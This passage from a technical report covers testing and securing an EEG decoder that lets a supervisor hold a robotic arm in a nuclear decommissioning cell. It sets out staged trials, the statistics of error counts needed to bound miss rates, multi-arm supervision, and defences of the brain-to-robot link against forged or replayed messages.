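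ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a second project, in which more than 20 people from ten organisations discussed four industry examples. Contributors included Sellafield, the Health and Safety Executive and the University of York. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team will make any future decisions about AI systems. A site that wanted to use an EEG decoder could cite these discussions but would still have to make its own case.

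### Testing in stages

The engineers could give the decoder more influence only as the evidence improved.

| Stage | What happens | What the engineers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The final software processes stored EEG, including recordings with added faults | Whether it is fast enough and marks bad data as unavailable |
| Simulation | Supervisors wear the cap and watch a simulated cell with planted mistakes | How many noticed mistakes the decoder misses for each person |
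| Silent running | The decoder runs during real work but cannot affect the arm | How often it would have held the arm correctly, and how often needlessly |
| Limited authority | The decoder can hold the arm before a cut, in one cell with drained pipes | Whether it prevents wrong cuts without making supervisors less careful |

Replayed EEG has to use the same timing as the final system. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* replayed EEG in two-second windows to train a simulated robot. A real arm moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel half a metre in that time, so a decoder that worked well with two-second windows might still be too slow to stop a saw.

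Simulation can produce robot mistakes much faster than real work does, and nobody gets hurt if the decoder misses one. But supervisors who expect planted mistakes probably watch more closely than they would during a quiet night shift.

During silent running, the supervisor would press a button whenever she noticed a mistake. Reviewers would watch video of every action and mark the mistakes without seeing the decoder's output. Their marks would show which mistakes the supervisor missed and which the decoder missed, and would allow the direct comparison between button and brain signal that earlier studies lack.

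Once the decoder has limited authority, a supervisor may watch less carefully because she expects it to help. The engineers should therefore continue to measure how many mistakes she reports. If that number falls, or if the decoder causes too many needless holds, they should return to silent running.

### How many errors are enough?

Suppose the decoder catches every error in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the errors are independent, the probability of getting through n errors without a miss is:

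(1 − p)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, the probability of zero misses falls below 5% at 299 noticed errors. Zero misses in about 300 noticed errors therefore supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The arm makes one error per 100 actions, so collecting 300 noticed errors takes about 30,000 actions, or 500 hours of work, if the supervisor notices every error. If the supervisor notices only 90% of them, it takes about 33,000 actions.

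| Miss rate to rule out | Noticed errors needed, with no misses | Actions at one error per 100 | Hours at 60 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 1,400 | 23 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 2,900 | 48 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 5,900 | 98 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 29,900 | 498 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 299,500 | 4,992 |

These are minimum figures. If the decoder misses one error, the test must include 473 errors to support the same 1% claim, and if it misses two, the test must include 628. The engineers must choose the size of the test beforehand, because the 95% confidence level would not hold if they could keep extending the test until the result looked good.

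A decoder that misses one error in five would have only about a 0.15% chance of getting through even the 29-error test without a miss. The longer test would make sense only for a decoder much better than those tested so far.

The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. If ten supervisors each observe 30 robot errors, the combined result describes their average. If the decoder misses none of one supervisor's 30, that rules out only miss rates of about 10% or more for that person. The errors have to be varied, because 300 approaches to the wrong pipe would not show how the decoder responds to a slipping grip. A software update that changes the decoder's output would require repeating at least part of the test.

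Silent running would also produce about 29,700 correct actions, enough to estimate precisely the false-alarm rate, which matters most when errors are this rare.

### Several arms and several supervisors

A company might want one supervisor to watch four arms. An ErrP would show that she had noticed a mistake but not which arm had made it. If each arm starts one action a minute at a random time, about 8% of its actions begin within 0.8 seconds of another arm's. In those cases, the decoder could not reliably use timing to identify which arm had made the mistake.

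Divided attention is a bigger problem. If an operator divides her time equally between four screens and notices mistakes only on the one she is watching, she sees a quarter of them. A decoder with 80% sensitivity would then detect only a fifth of all mistakes.

The arms could take turns instead. Each would wait short of its pipe until its picture filled the main screen, then make the last part of its approach while the others held still or did something harmless. If this took five seconds, she would have to watch the four arms for a total of 20 seconds of every minute. The controller could then identify the arm she was supposed to be watching, and an eye tracker could check that she was looking at it. Kirchner and colleagues solved a simpler version of the problem by giving each simulated robot a colour and using that colour in the task messages.

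If the source of a signal is still unclear, the controller should hold every arm that is about to cut and ask the supervisor to identify the source. It should not use the signal to train any arm, because doing so could penalize one that was working correctly.

The site also needs the right decoder for each person. It could load a supervisor's settings when she signs in with her badge, then run a short test to check that she has the right cap and her own settings. During a handover, the decoder should stay disabled until the new supervisor has passed the test and taken control by hand.

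If 12 supervisors shared the work over several shifts and each had to notice 299 errors in individual testing, the site would need almost 6,000 hours of arm operation. Most sites would probably have to collect many of those errors in simulation and accept weaker evidence about performance during real work.

### Securing the brain-to-robot link

The supervisor may not be on the site. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield Ltd and AtkinsRéalis reach new robotics milestone* describes operators who used a secure connection to control a robot at Sellafield from a science park elsewhere in Cumbria. An EEG system would give an attacker another device and another stream of messages to target.

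An attacker could send false detections to keep the arm from working, or block real ones to let a mistake go ahead. They could also record a "no error seen" message and resend it later to hide that the cap was off. The controller should accept only messages that carry a valid digital signature, the next number in the sequence and a recent timestamp.

Restricting the decoder's authority also limits the damage an attacker can do. If its messages can only hold the arm before a cut, a forged message wastes time but cannot start the saw. If an attacker blocks the messages, the cell loses the extra warning but keeps its other protections. The emergency stop needs its own connection so that a fault in the EEG link, or an attack on it, cannot also disable the stop.

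The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device does not create a hazard. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks, and the machine must record changes to its software. In the example cell, a technician therefore could not simply plug a new headset into the controller or load an updated decoder between shifts. The controller would have to keep the EEG warning off until it had confirmed that the site had approved both the headset and the decoder.
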